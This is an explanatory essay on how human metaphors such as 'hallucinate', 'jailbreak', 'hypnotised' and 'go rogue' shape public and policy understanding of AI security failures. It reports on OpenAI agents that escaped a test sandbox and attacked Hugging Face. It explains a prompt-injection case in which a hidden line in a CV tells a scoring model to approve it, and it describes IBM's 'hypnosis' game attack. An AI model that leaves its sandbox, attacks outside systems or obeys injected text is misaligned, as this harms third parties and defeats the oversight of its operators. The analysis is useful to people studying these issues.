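# Human metaphors in AI security news and their effect on public and policy understanding

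## The words and the failures they name

Journalists often describe the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) in words borrowed from human life, as do the researchers and companies whose work they report. A chatbot that produces a false statement "hallucinates". A user who gets round its refusals has "jailbroken" it, and a program that breaks out of a test has "escaped" or "gone rogue". Critics think these words mislead the public and lawmakers about what went wrong and who should answer for it, while defenders find them useful, or at least harmless.

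Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), a news story published in Scientific American on 22 July, has a typical headline. A reader who knows nothing about the subject comes away thinking that an agent betrayed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and that the company is embarrassed. In ordinary English, an agent is a spy or somebody who acts for somebody else, and an agent who goes rogue has rejected their orders. "Triggering" implies that this rebellion started the hack, and "admits" implies that OpenAI is confessing, although apparently to somebody else's misconduct.

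Booth (2026) gave a fuller account in Time magazine, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

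In a second Scientific American article published the same day, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote that "rogue" suggests an agent that rebelled or became malicious. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told him the agent had done neither: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward added that the agent's way out was "to cheat", which is also a human word. His objection is only partly convincing, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. If "rogue" means only that an AI agent acted outside what its operator intended or allowed, the headline is correct, and any problem would come from readers also inferring rebellion or malice.

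### Metaphors, frames and threat models

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, and readers apply some of what they know about the second thing to the first. Anthropomorphism is a special case where a writer describes a non-human thing as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Many computer metaphors, such as "firewall", are not anthropomorphic.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, culprits and remedies more prominent than others, with or without metaphor. Time's headline on Booth's article described OpenAI as losing control, while Scientific American's headline on Cameron's article described the agent as going rogue. Both are fair descriptions of the same event, but they differ in whether the company or the program is the subject of the verb. Researchers call it a framing effect when the presentation of an issue, rather than its facts,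 changes people's judgments. Only experiments can settle whether a word like "rogue" has such an effect.

Security engineers use threat models to describe who might attack a system, by what route, with what access and to what harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on AI in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model helps defenders decide where to spend money. It is also a fair check on a metaphor. If a story gives readers the wrong idea of who the attacker is or what route the attack takes, it has misdescribed the attack.

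### What the machines do

A language model is a program trained to continue text. During pretraining, its developer runs an enormous amount of writing through it, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and adjusts its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the writing. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer uses example answers and ratings of answers to make the model respond to questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. When someone uses the finished model, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

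A chatbot is a language model given text in a particular layout. The text starts with standing instructions from the company that runs the service, which engineers call the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model processes all of it as one long string.

Even so, the output need not be shallow. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, statistically, producing text token by token is no more significant than human speakers producing one word at a time.

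An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. An ordinary program reads the model's output. When the output contains a request, such as to search the web or run a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. NIST's glossary describes agents as software taking "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal", which here means that the model chooses the steps toward a goal set by a person. For risky tests, developers run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

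### Hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for false or invented output that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research for general readers, is the plainest account of why this happens. It identifies two causes, one in each stage of training. During pretraining, the model is trained on fluent text with no labels for true and false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern they could learn. OpenAI compares the task to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to work out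 a pet's birthday from its photograph.

The paper turns this into a theorem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half of them picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of possible errors. Now use the model as a judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it. Write err for the share of falsehoods in what the model itself generates, and err_IIV for the share of the pile that this judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is It Valid"). Then

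err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at the threshold, a quantity that the authors argue is small after pretraining. The factor of two is easy to see for a falsehood that the judge wrongly accepts. Such a statement has, by the rule, more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, while in the pile it counted for only half of 1/|E|. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the judge can do little better than chance, and twice a half is one: a model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one. A related bound concerns facts that turn up exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts do, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

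Post-training should remove these errors, but it only partly does. OpenAI attributes those that remain to how developers grade their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than declining to answer. A guessed birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. OpenAI's figures for one factual test show how this affects rankings. Its older model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing a birthday would lose 0.99 of a point on average, and declining to answer would score better. OpenAI recommends a change of this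 sort, and it denies that hallucinations are inevitable or mysterious.

A person who hallucinates has, as United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025) puts it, "a profound sensory experience of something that isn't there". A chatbot answering a question about a birthday has no such experience, and it produces true and false dates by the same process. Kalai and colleagues say the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", but they keep the word. They prefer to compare the chatbot to a student bluffing in an exam, which is an equally human metaphor but directs the reader to the grading, where they think the remedy is.

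"Hallucination" meant a mistaken belief before it meant a vision. Grammarphobia (2023), a blog on English usage, traces both senses to the mid-seventeenth century. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces the word's use in computing to a 1982 report in which John Tait complained of a text-analysis program that found in its input whatever it expected to find. Eric Mjolsness used the word in a 1985 thesis (1986, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*) for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input. Popular accounts usually start the word's history in computing too late, either with image processing around 2000 or with a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and a 2018 paper on machine translation.

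Tait's early use of "hallucination" referred to a failure, but Mjolsness used the word for the intended result. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (1999) used it the same way. It described a method for adding plausible detail to small, blurred pictures of faces, and all the added pixels were considered hallucinated, including the good ones. Chatbot makers adopted the word in the sense of a fault. Pearson argues that this use suggests the rest of the output is a report on reality.

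### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Post-training teaches the model to respond to certain requests with text like "I can't help with that", but this is only a learned tendency, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. A user can make compliance more likely than refusal by putting a forbidden request in an unusual setting. In this threat model, the attacker is the user, who has the same access as any customer, and the harm comes from what the user does with the output.

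Merriam-Webster's *jailbreak* entry dates the noun, meaning an escape from jail, to 1910, and the verb, meaning to remove built-in limits from a device, to 2007. The iPhone came out that year, and A Way with Words' *jailbreak* page includes a blogger's announcement from 8 October 2007 that programmers had managed to "jailbreak" a new version of its software. The practice later led to legal disputes. The phone sense may come from Unix, whose administrators had long confined programs to one part of the file system, called that part a jail, and spoke of breaking out of it.

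Prompt injection is an attack in which a model takes text from a third party, such as a web page, as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that instructs a model to score job applications and then pastes in each CV. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The attack works because the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's line reach the model as tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in how that sequence is built marks one as a command and the other as material to read.

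In this kind of prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger who may never touch the system and the victim is its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. People still confuse the two terms, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Official usage doesn't help much, because NIST also lists a "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the system's own user. The narrower sense, with a third party, is more useful to newspaper readers because the defences differ. Jailbreaks call for a model that refuses more reliably, while injected text calls for limits on what an agent may do after it has read a stranger's email.

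The word "injection" comes from a database attack rather than a human situation. In an SQL injection, the attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs it as a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. Willison is often credited with the term, but he traces it to another Twitter user. On 13 May 2022, four months before Willison used the term, that user asked whether programs built on the language model GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection.

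The comparison with databases has also misled specialists. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a government engineer, reports that many security professionals assume prompt injection is the same sort of problem. He warns that it may never have the same sort of fix, because a language model has no separate channel for data. He turns instead to a human metaphor and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The confused deputy is an old term in computer security for a trusted program that an outsider steers into misusing its privileges.

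### Hypnosis

A model computes each new token from the whole conversation, so an early instruction continues to affect later answers. A model that follows an instruction to give wrong answers and never mention that they are wrong will do so until the conversation ends. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and a new conversation starts without the instruction.

IBM's security researchers called this hypnosis in August 2023. Axios' *IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT into hacking* (2023) reported that Chenta Lee of IBM had told several chatbots they were playing a game whose rules called for wrong answers. "By default, an LLM [large language model] wants to win a game", Lee said. The name suited headline writers, including Gizmodo's, who used it in *'Hypnotized' ChatGPT and Bard Will Convince Users to Pay Ransoms*.

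The word "hypnotised" suggests a hypnotist and a subject who later acts on a suggestion without knowing why. The comparison fits in part, because the instruction persists and a user who arrives later can't see it. But nothing in the chatbot corresponds to the trance. Hypnosis puts a person into an unusual state, whereas a chatbot that follows instructions from earlier in its text is doing what it does in every conversation, including the useful ones. El Atillah's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Bard can be 'hypnotised' to leak information* includes IBM's remark that the game went on only while the user stayed in the same conversation, a limit that readers are unlikely to guess from the word.

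### Going rogue

The press calls an AI agent "rogue" when it acts outside what its operator intended or allowed. The word describes a result that several mechanisms can produce. An operator gives an agent a goal in words and limits it with further instructions and with technical barriers such as a sandbox. As the agent tries different steps toward the goal, it may take one that the operator never thought to forbid, or forbade only in words, if the barriers don't block it. Stokel-Walker described the July 2026 incident in roughly these terms, as an agent that pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it left the test environment. But an agent may also overstep because it has read instructions injected by a stranger, or because training has given it tendencies that its developer did not want and did not notice. A security team would treat these as three separate problems, though headlines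 can use "rogue" for all of them.

The phrase "going rogue" has been applied to elephants, politicians and AI. *We're Going Rogue*, Shea's article for the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, says that "rogue" has meant a human scoundrel since the fifteenth century and a violent elephant since at least 1835. Its earliest examples of "going rogue" come from the 1920s and concern elephants, including a circus man's remark that "when an elephant goes rogue he never reforms". Sarah Palin's 2009 memoir extended the phrase to politicians who defy their party. Merriam-Webster's dictionary entry, *Go rogue*, dates the first known use to 1905, and its current examples include sentences about AI from CNBC, Forbes and Fortune, all published in October and November 2026.

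People attributed a rogue elephant's violence to injury or separation from the herd, and no one thought it had betrayed a cause. A reader who associates "rogue" with elephants will think of a dangerous animal and perhaps its keeper, while one who associates it with spies will think of treason.

### How much each word attributes

These words imply very different things about the machine. "Hallucinate", "hypnotize" and "deceive" imply the most, because all three presuppose a mind. Something that hallucinates has experiences, and something that deceives, in the full sense, believes one thing and intends someone else to believe another. "Trick", the verb in the Axios headline, also presupposes a mind, since only something with beliefs can be tricked.

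"Go rogue" and "escape" both presuppose an actor that moves against a restraint, but they leave open what goes on inside it. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, a CNN report on the same OpenAI incident, opened with biologists and the rules that stop dangerous viruses from escaping. Because a virus can escape without wanting anything, her comparison makes "escape" imply much less about a mind. It also moves attention to the laboratory and its rules, even though the report's headline describes the model as going rogue.

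"Sandbox" and "jailbreak" mainly describe an enclosure and something getting past it. "Jailbreak" is only partly anthropomorphic. When a phone is jailbroken, the owner does the breaking, and nobody thinks the phone wanted to escape. Likewise, a chatbot's user is the one who breaks through the model's restrictions. But jails hold people and chatbots talk, so readers can easily imagine the model as a prisoner who wanted to get out all along. "Prompt injection" attributes nothing human to the model, yet it still misled the professionals David C had in mind. A term's anthropomorphism is therefore a poor guide to how much confusion it causes.

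None of this shows that ordinary readers are confused, either. People who say that a car "refuses to start" still call a mechanic, and they may not take "went rogue" literally either. The worry is that these words might produce three distortions, each of which could occur without the others.

1. **The attack.** Readers may get the threat model wrong. They might think that a "hypnotized" chatbot stays that way for everybody, or look for a rebellious machine where a stranger had planted text on a web page.
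2. **Responsibility.** If the agent went rogue, blame may settle on the agent, and less of it on the people who chose its goal, built its sandbox and decided to run the test. "Admits" pulls the other way in the Scientific American headline, and which pull is stronger is a question about readers.
3. **Regulation.** Lawmakers who picture a machine with a will of its own may write rules against rebellion and neglect software security, testing and liability. The opposite mistake is also possible: officials who hear only of "errors" and "artifacts" may be slow to act on agents that really do get out of their operators' control.

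## The case against describing AI failures in human terms

Linguists, philosophers, privacy lawyers and policy analysts have objected to describing AI failures in human terms. They disagree about how much blame the AI companies deserve, but most of them rely on the same argument.

1. Words such as "hallucinate", "decide" and "go rogue" imply that a machine perceives, thinks or wants something.
2. Readers accept the implication, at least in part, and draw conclusions from it.
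3. Those conclusions are false. Readers overestimate what the machine can do, misunderstand why it failed and blame the wrong party.
4. Lawmakers share the false picture, or answer to voters who do, and write worse rules because of it.

The critics' claim about what the words imply concerns meaning, and it is hard to dispute for "hallucinate" or "deceive". Experiments and legislative records can test their claims about readers and lawmakers. Whether the readers' conclusions are false is only partly a factual question. Investigators can establish why an agent left its sandbox and who set it running, but philosophers disagree about whether a model has anything that deserves to be called a goal or a belief. The critics need all four claims to make their case. Someone could agree that "rogue" implies rebellion, and that many readers imagine one, and still doubt that any legislator would vote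 differently as a result.

The objection to describing programs in human terms dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see if he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the same habit in the names of AI tests, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and others named after reading comprehension and language understanding. When programs scored well on tests of this kind, news outlets ran headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

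McDermott thought such a researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent", so a program could in principle earn its name. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, are stricter. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. The difference matters more as models improve, because a word that was a boast in 1976 may since have become a fair description by McDermott's standard, while no result could make it fair by Bender and Inie's. A reader who thinks their standard too strict will reject much of what they say about exaggeration, but their other main complaint doesn't depend on it.

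### The people missing from the sentence

That other complaint concerns responsibility. Bender and Inie set out their position in a paper with Peter Zukerman, published in First Monday in February 2026. They looked at scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, and sorted the human wording into eight categories. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists them as thinking, the products of thinking, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, names and pronouns, and biology. Some of the wording is easy to miss, such as the verbs "ignored" and "coaxed", which come easily to anyone describing a jailbreak. Saying that a model "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention, and saying that a user "coaxed" it implies that it has feelings.

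Agency is the category most relevant to blame. "ChatGPT helps the students" presents the program as the one acting. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, published in June 2026, Bender and Inie wrote that such phrases "often serve to obfuscate the interests and goals of people". They would rather say that the students used ChatGPT, and they dislike the term "AI agent" for the same reason. This is a serious point when applied to security. If an agent with access to a company's email sends a confidential file to a stranger, "the agent leaked the file" leaves out the people who connected it to the email, chose its permissions and sold it as fit for the job.

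Reporters who put a person back into the sentence still have to choose which person, though. "The students used ChatGPT" leaves out OpenAI, just as the original did. In a prompt injection case, naming the user could do harm, because the user is the victim. A sentence that blamed the user for the leak would omit both the stranger who planted the text and the company that sold the agent. The critics need a rule that reporters should name the people whose decisions made the failure possible.

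In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio connects the Hugging Face attack to decisions made at OpenAI. He grants that nobody there typed an order to hack Hugging Face, but writes that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards, set them some tasks that no model had ever solved, and failed to monitor the run. A story that leaves out those decisions describes what he calls "the system from nowhere", a machine that seems to have been designed by nobody. He suggests that the models were less "rogue" than "off leash", which still compares them to an animal, but one with an owner.

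Salvaggio also objects to the way people count agents. OpenAI's report described 1,200 agents that left notes for one another. Readers may picture 1,200 independent actors, but the agents were one model run 1,200 times, so a single flaw could appear in every copy. The number could mislead people about the cause as easily as "rogue" does, even though it doesn't describe the agents in human terms.

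Salvaggio took his facts from reports by OpenAI itself and by METR, an independent evaluator, so the decisions that the word "rogue" supposedly hides were public. Far more people surely read headlines than technical reports, as Salvaggio could answer, but his case then depends on what those people concluded from the headlines, and his essay includes no data on that.

### From headlines to statutes

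*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, focuses more on legislation than on newspapers. It concedes that human terms may be harmless in everyday conversation. They are riskier in a statute, because "AI makes a decision" describes two events as one. Suppose a bank's program gives a loan applicant a score of 580, and the bank refuses everybody below 600. The program produced the score, but the bank set the cutoff, chose to use the program, and refused the loan. People also chose the program's training data and the result it was tuned to achieve. A law that describes the whole sequence as the AI's decision makes it easier for the bank to argue that the refusal wasn't its own.

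Human verbs also make poor specifications. A government that buys a system to "see an apple" can't check whether the system does so. It needs to state what sort of images the system must handle and what error rate is acceptable. This part of Brookings' argument seems sound whatever one thinks about machine minds, because it concerns whether the requirement can be tested.

Brookings points out, as most other critics do not, that "hallucination" lumps together failures with different causes: missing source material, an unclear request, plausible text that nobody verified, and manipulation of the training data. Manipulating the training data can be an attack, but an official who hears only that a chatbot hallucinated has no particular reason to ask whether someone caused it.

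Brookings notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, which weakens the accountability argument. A statute can define AI as a system that "makes" decisions and still place every duty on the company that uses it. The argument would be much stronger with a case in which a company escaped liability, or a regulator held back, because of the wording. Brookings expects better drafting to improve outcomes only "at the margin".

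In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, writes without hedging that the metaphors "derail legal and policy frameworks". The article appeared in late September, after President Trump had urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That month, the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had dominated the policy debate. Sinha argues that the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype rest on the same flawed metaphors. "AI" covers many technologies that have overlapping similarities but no common essence, much as the legal scholar Daniel Solove has said of the things people call privacy. That would favour separate rules for separate uses over a law about machines that might rebel.

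This view of regulation is reasonable, but the role it gives to metaphor is uncertain. Trump's speech presented AI as a race that one country would win. He may have already wanted a race and picked the grander word to suit it. To show that words derail laws, one would have to find lawmakers who would have acted differently if they had heard the same facts in other terms.

### Two charges that critics run together

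In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, collect and criticize headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". They argue that such language makes AI products look more capable than they are, and that it draws attention away from the developers who should answer for the harm. The two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other, though critics often treat them as one.

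One objection is that human terms exaggerate what AI systems can do. Proving this requires comparing what readers think a system can do with what it can actually do. Exaggeration might lead readers to trust a system too much, as when someone sees that a chatbot writes well and assumes that it also gives sound medical advice. It might equally make them afraid. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, Davis (2026) warns journalists that attributing motives and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat they pose.

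The Hugging Face attack fits this charge badly. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so a reader who took "rogue" to mean that they were highly capable hackers was right, though the word might still have misled that reader about motive. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji wrote in January that the evidence did not support the industry's talk of AI as "agents" in a meaningful way, citing, among other evidence, a report that 95% of corporate AI pilots had produced no return. That figure measures business results, which are weak evidence of what a model can do, and the attack came six months later. Critics who base their case on what AI cannot do are likely to face more counterexamples like this attack.

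Wording can excuse companies even when it doesn't exaggerate what a machine can do. Engineers used to say that a program that did something unintended had a bug. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that engineers now often call such a system "misaligned", meaning that its objectives don't match human values. Neither term makes the machine sound cleverer than it is, but a bug is plainly the fault of whoever wrote or tested the program, while misalignment sounds like a problem for humanity in general.

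The two charges may even conflict. The more powerful and wilful a product appears, the more care people can expect from the company that made it, and the stranger it seems that the company ran it where it could reach the internet. Readers who believe that an agent rebelled might blame OpenAI less because it didn't intend the attack, or more because it built something that rebels. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji assume that attributing autonomy to a product helps its maker. They could be right, but only evidence about how people assign blame can show it.

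*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes a better documented case of a company benefiting. Around New Year 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized images of women and girls. Reuters asked xAI for comment and got its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reuters then quoted a post expressing deep regret and promising a review, which Grok had written after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". Other outlets apparently adapted the story. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologized, and CNBC that it was fixing its safeguards. For a while xAI got credit for taking action, although it had announced nothing.

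Here experienced journalists did draw a false conclusion about who had spoken and what was being done, but a first-person post from an official-looking account had misled them before any headline was written. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human features built into a product from human language used to describe it. Much of the critics' evidence is about product features. Brookings, for instance, cites findings that realistic voices, named personas and displays of emotion increase trust. Those findings can't be applied to headlines, which have no voice or persona. When Inie and colleagues tested descriptions on 954 people, they found no overall increase in trust from human wording. This result counts against the critics' case, and Bender and Inie, two of those critics, deserve credit for publishing it.

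### The commercial motive

Nearly all the critics say that human terms benefit AI companies. Bender and Inie complain that the media have let the sellers of AI set the terms of the debate, "right down to the terminology". LaCroix and colleagues, two philosophers at Durham University and a researcher at Hugging Face, have given the most careful account of how this might work. They coined the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", which means using a term with a narrow technical definition so that it evokes its familiar meaning, while keeping the technical definition to fall back on.

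One of their examples is "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate text before its answer. The paper that made the method famous, by Wei and colleagues, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". A reader who sees only the title is told that models reason, while a defender can point sceptics to the caveat. Google's description of AI agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" works similarly, because an engineer who is questioned can fall back on the plain technical definition.

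LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers and companies responsible for continuing to use terms that people will foreseeably misread, when the misreading brings attention and money. LaCroix and colleagues don't accuse anyone of planning this, but they add that scare quotes and disclaimers don't remove the responsibility.

A November 2026 study in the journal *AI and Ethics* used the same word to make a stronger accusation. In Simon Fraser University's announcement of the study, *'Glosslighting' the public* (2026), the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent calls the language of AI "intentionally confusing" and says that public misunderstanding has worsened over time. The study groups industry terms by their alleged harm. "Hallucination", "co-pilot" and "agentic AI" divert attention from the causes of a system's behaviour and from the people in charge; "the cloud" and "data mining" hide environmental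 and social costs; and "superintelligence" and "existential risk" distract from present problems.

Simon Fraser University gives no sample of texts or readers and no method of measuring understanding, so the trend Vincent describes is, for now, an assertion. The list also goes well beyond human metaphors, and the industry didn't invent all of its terms. Philosophers introduced "existential risk", and "data subjects" comes from European data protection law. The list is a useful catalogue of ways a term can hide something, but it can't show that anyone chose the terms for that purpose.

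An incentive isn't enough to show that companies use human terms for commercial advantage, since companies don't do everything they have an incentive to do. The best evidence would be internal, such as a marketing test in which a company compared a human term with a plain one and kept the human one because customers trusted it more. The next best would be evidence that companies change their vocabulary with the audience. If a firm advertised that its product reasons but told a court that it merely predicts text, that would document the retreat that LaCroix and colleagues describe. They also cite research by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might profit by marketing to them. This shows that ignorance can be good for sales, but not that human terms cause the ignorance.

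The history of these words only partly supports the critics. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract funding for a summer workshop, so the financial motive is as old as the field, though McCarthy was an academic with no product to sell. "Hallucination" and "jailbreak" didn't begin as marketing terms, and few companies would choose "rogue" to describe their own product. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji acknowledge that journalists have their own reason to write frightening headlines, because people click on them. The critics' claim therefore seems much more plausible if it doesn't assume that companies spread this language deliberately. Companies can profit from words they didn't invent, and a company that keeps using a word after learning how the public misreads it bears some responsibility. This version of the claim still assumes that the public does misread these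 words.

### Cars, ships and chatbots

People have long talked about machines as if they were alive. Sailors call a ship "she", and drivers call a car stubborn. In response to Bender and Inie, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that we also talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and asked, "Are we really fooled?"

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, agrees that such talk about cars and ships is normal. She told Ball that people have to suppress the habit when the thing "gets too close to actually being human". People are unlikely to believe that a car has opinions, because nothing else about the car suggests it. A chatbot answers questions, writes "I" and apologizes, so its behavior reinforces the figure of speech. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji add that knowing a chatbot isn't human offers little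 protection. Users of Eliza, a simple therapy program from the 1960s, became attached to it although they knew it was a machine.

This reply is persuasive about people who spend hours talking to a chatbot, but less so about readers of security news. Readers of a story about the Hugging Face attack were not talking to the models that carried it out, and had only the journalist's description to rely on. If the danger comes mainly from machines that talk, changing the verbs in news reports may do little to reduce it.

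LaCroix and colleagues give a reply that applies better to news. They accept that metaphors can help science. "Reward" and "learning", for example, passed from psychology into computing and then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine does. But they argue that until the 1990s, human terms for AI circulated mostly among specialists who understood the terms' limits. Newspaper readers don't have that shared understanding. Drivers know enough about cars not to take "refuses to start" literally, but few people know enough about AI agents to do the same with "went rogue", and readers may have no other account of the event to correct it with.

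Some critics of human terms would still allow them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, accepts them as shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit and separates what a system does from claims about what lies behind it. It also warns that impersonal comparisons can mislead. Comparing a language model to a library, for example, overlooks the model's ability to recombine information and produce something new. A journalist could meet the survey's condition by following "went rogue" with a sentence on what the agent had been told to do and which limits it crossed, though a headline seldom has room for this.

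## The case for describing AI failures in human terms

Most people who defend human terms for AI argue that the terms help people predict what a system will do, that avoiding them makes a real danger sound smaller, or that many of them have become ordinary technical vocabulary. They don't claim that a chatbot feels or perceives anything. These arguments justify different terms. The first, for instance, supports "trying to get the answers" better than "rogue," which gives people little help in predicting what a system will do.

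### Predicting the next step

The argument from prediction is much older than today's chatbots. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Dennett (1971) described three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. The player could trace the physical state of the computer's circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. A player who knew the program could work through its instructions, which is the design stance. Or the player could assume that the computer will make the best move available, given the goal of winning, the rules and its information about the board. This is the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

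By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, so in practice only the intentional stance worked. Dennett wrote that a player could refuse to treat the computer this way "and accept its checkmates". He thought the predictions didn't depend on whether the computer really had beliefs or was conscious. Someone who preferred to speak of its "information-store" would do the same calculation and get the same answer. But the intentional stance assumes that the machine is well designed for its goal, so it can't be used to predict a breakdown. Dennett expected people to switch to the design stance when they rewrote the program and to the physical stance when they repaired the machine.

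John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that attributing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state.

The same reasoning applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's security test. A complete description of their arithmetic would be accurate, but it would cover billions of operations per token, and forecasting from it would require running the model again. "It was trying to get the answers" is short and supports useful forecasts. If one route is closed, the agent will probably look for another, and it will head for wherever the answers are stored. A security team could act on that by guarding the answer key. "It rebelled against OpenAI" also attributes a goal, but a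 team relying on it would have expected sabotage at OpenAI and had no reason to worry about Hugging Face. Dennett's argument therefore favours a human term only when the term names a goal that fits the behaviour.

Researchers who study agents now make this defence explicitly. *Trilemma* (2026), a November study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, describes agents as deceiving one another. Its reason is that someone who infers a goal from the first half of an agent's run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't. The study makes no claim about mental states, and it concedes that an agent's written reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to say whether the agent held a particular belief at a given moment.

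An economist and a computer scientist have tested a version of the idea. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with an unknown result. They put 16 different questions to the model about each case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. If the model acts as though it has a belief about the patient, then a single number, z, between 0 and 1, should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed the simple rule

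log-odds of "yes" = a + b · log-odds of z

where a and b are constants fitted for each question. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked cases in the right order, a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

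This is good evidence that "believes" usefully describes what capable models do in such tasks, and it suggests that the word becomes more useful as models improve. But the tasks were narrow. Each concerned one yes-or-no fact, whereas an agent in a security test may take thousands of steps. Reporters also attribute goals to such an agent more often than they attribute beliefs.

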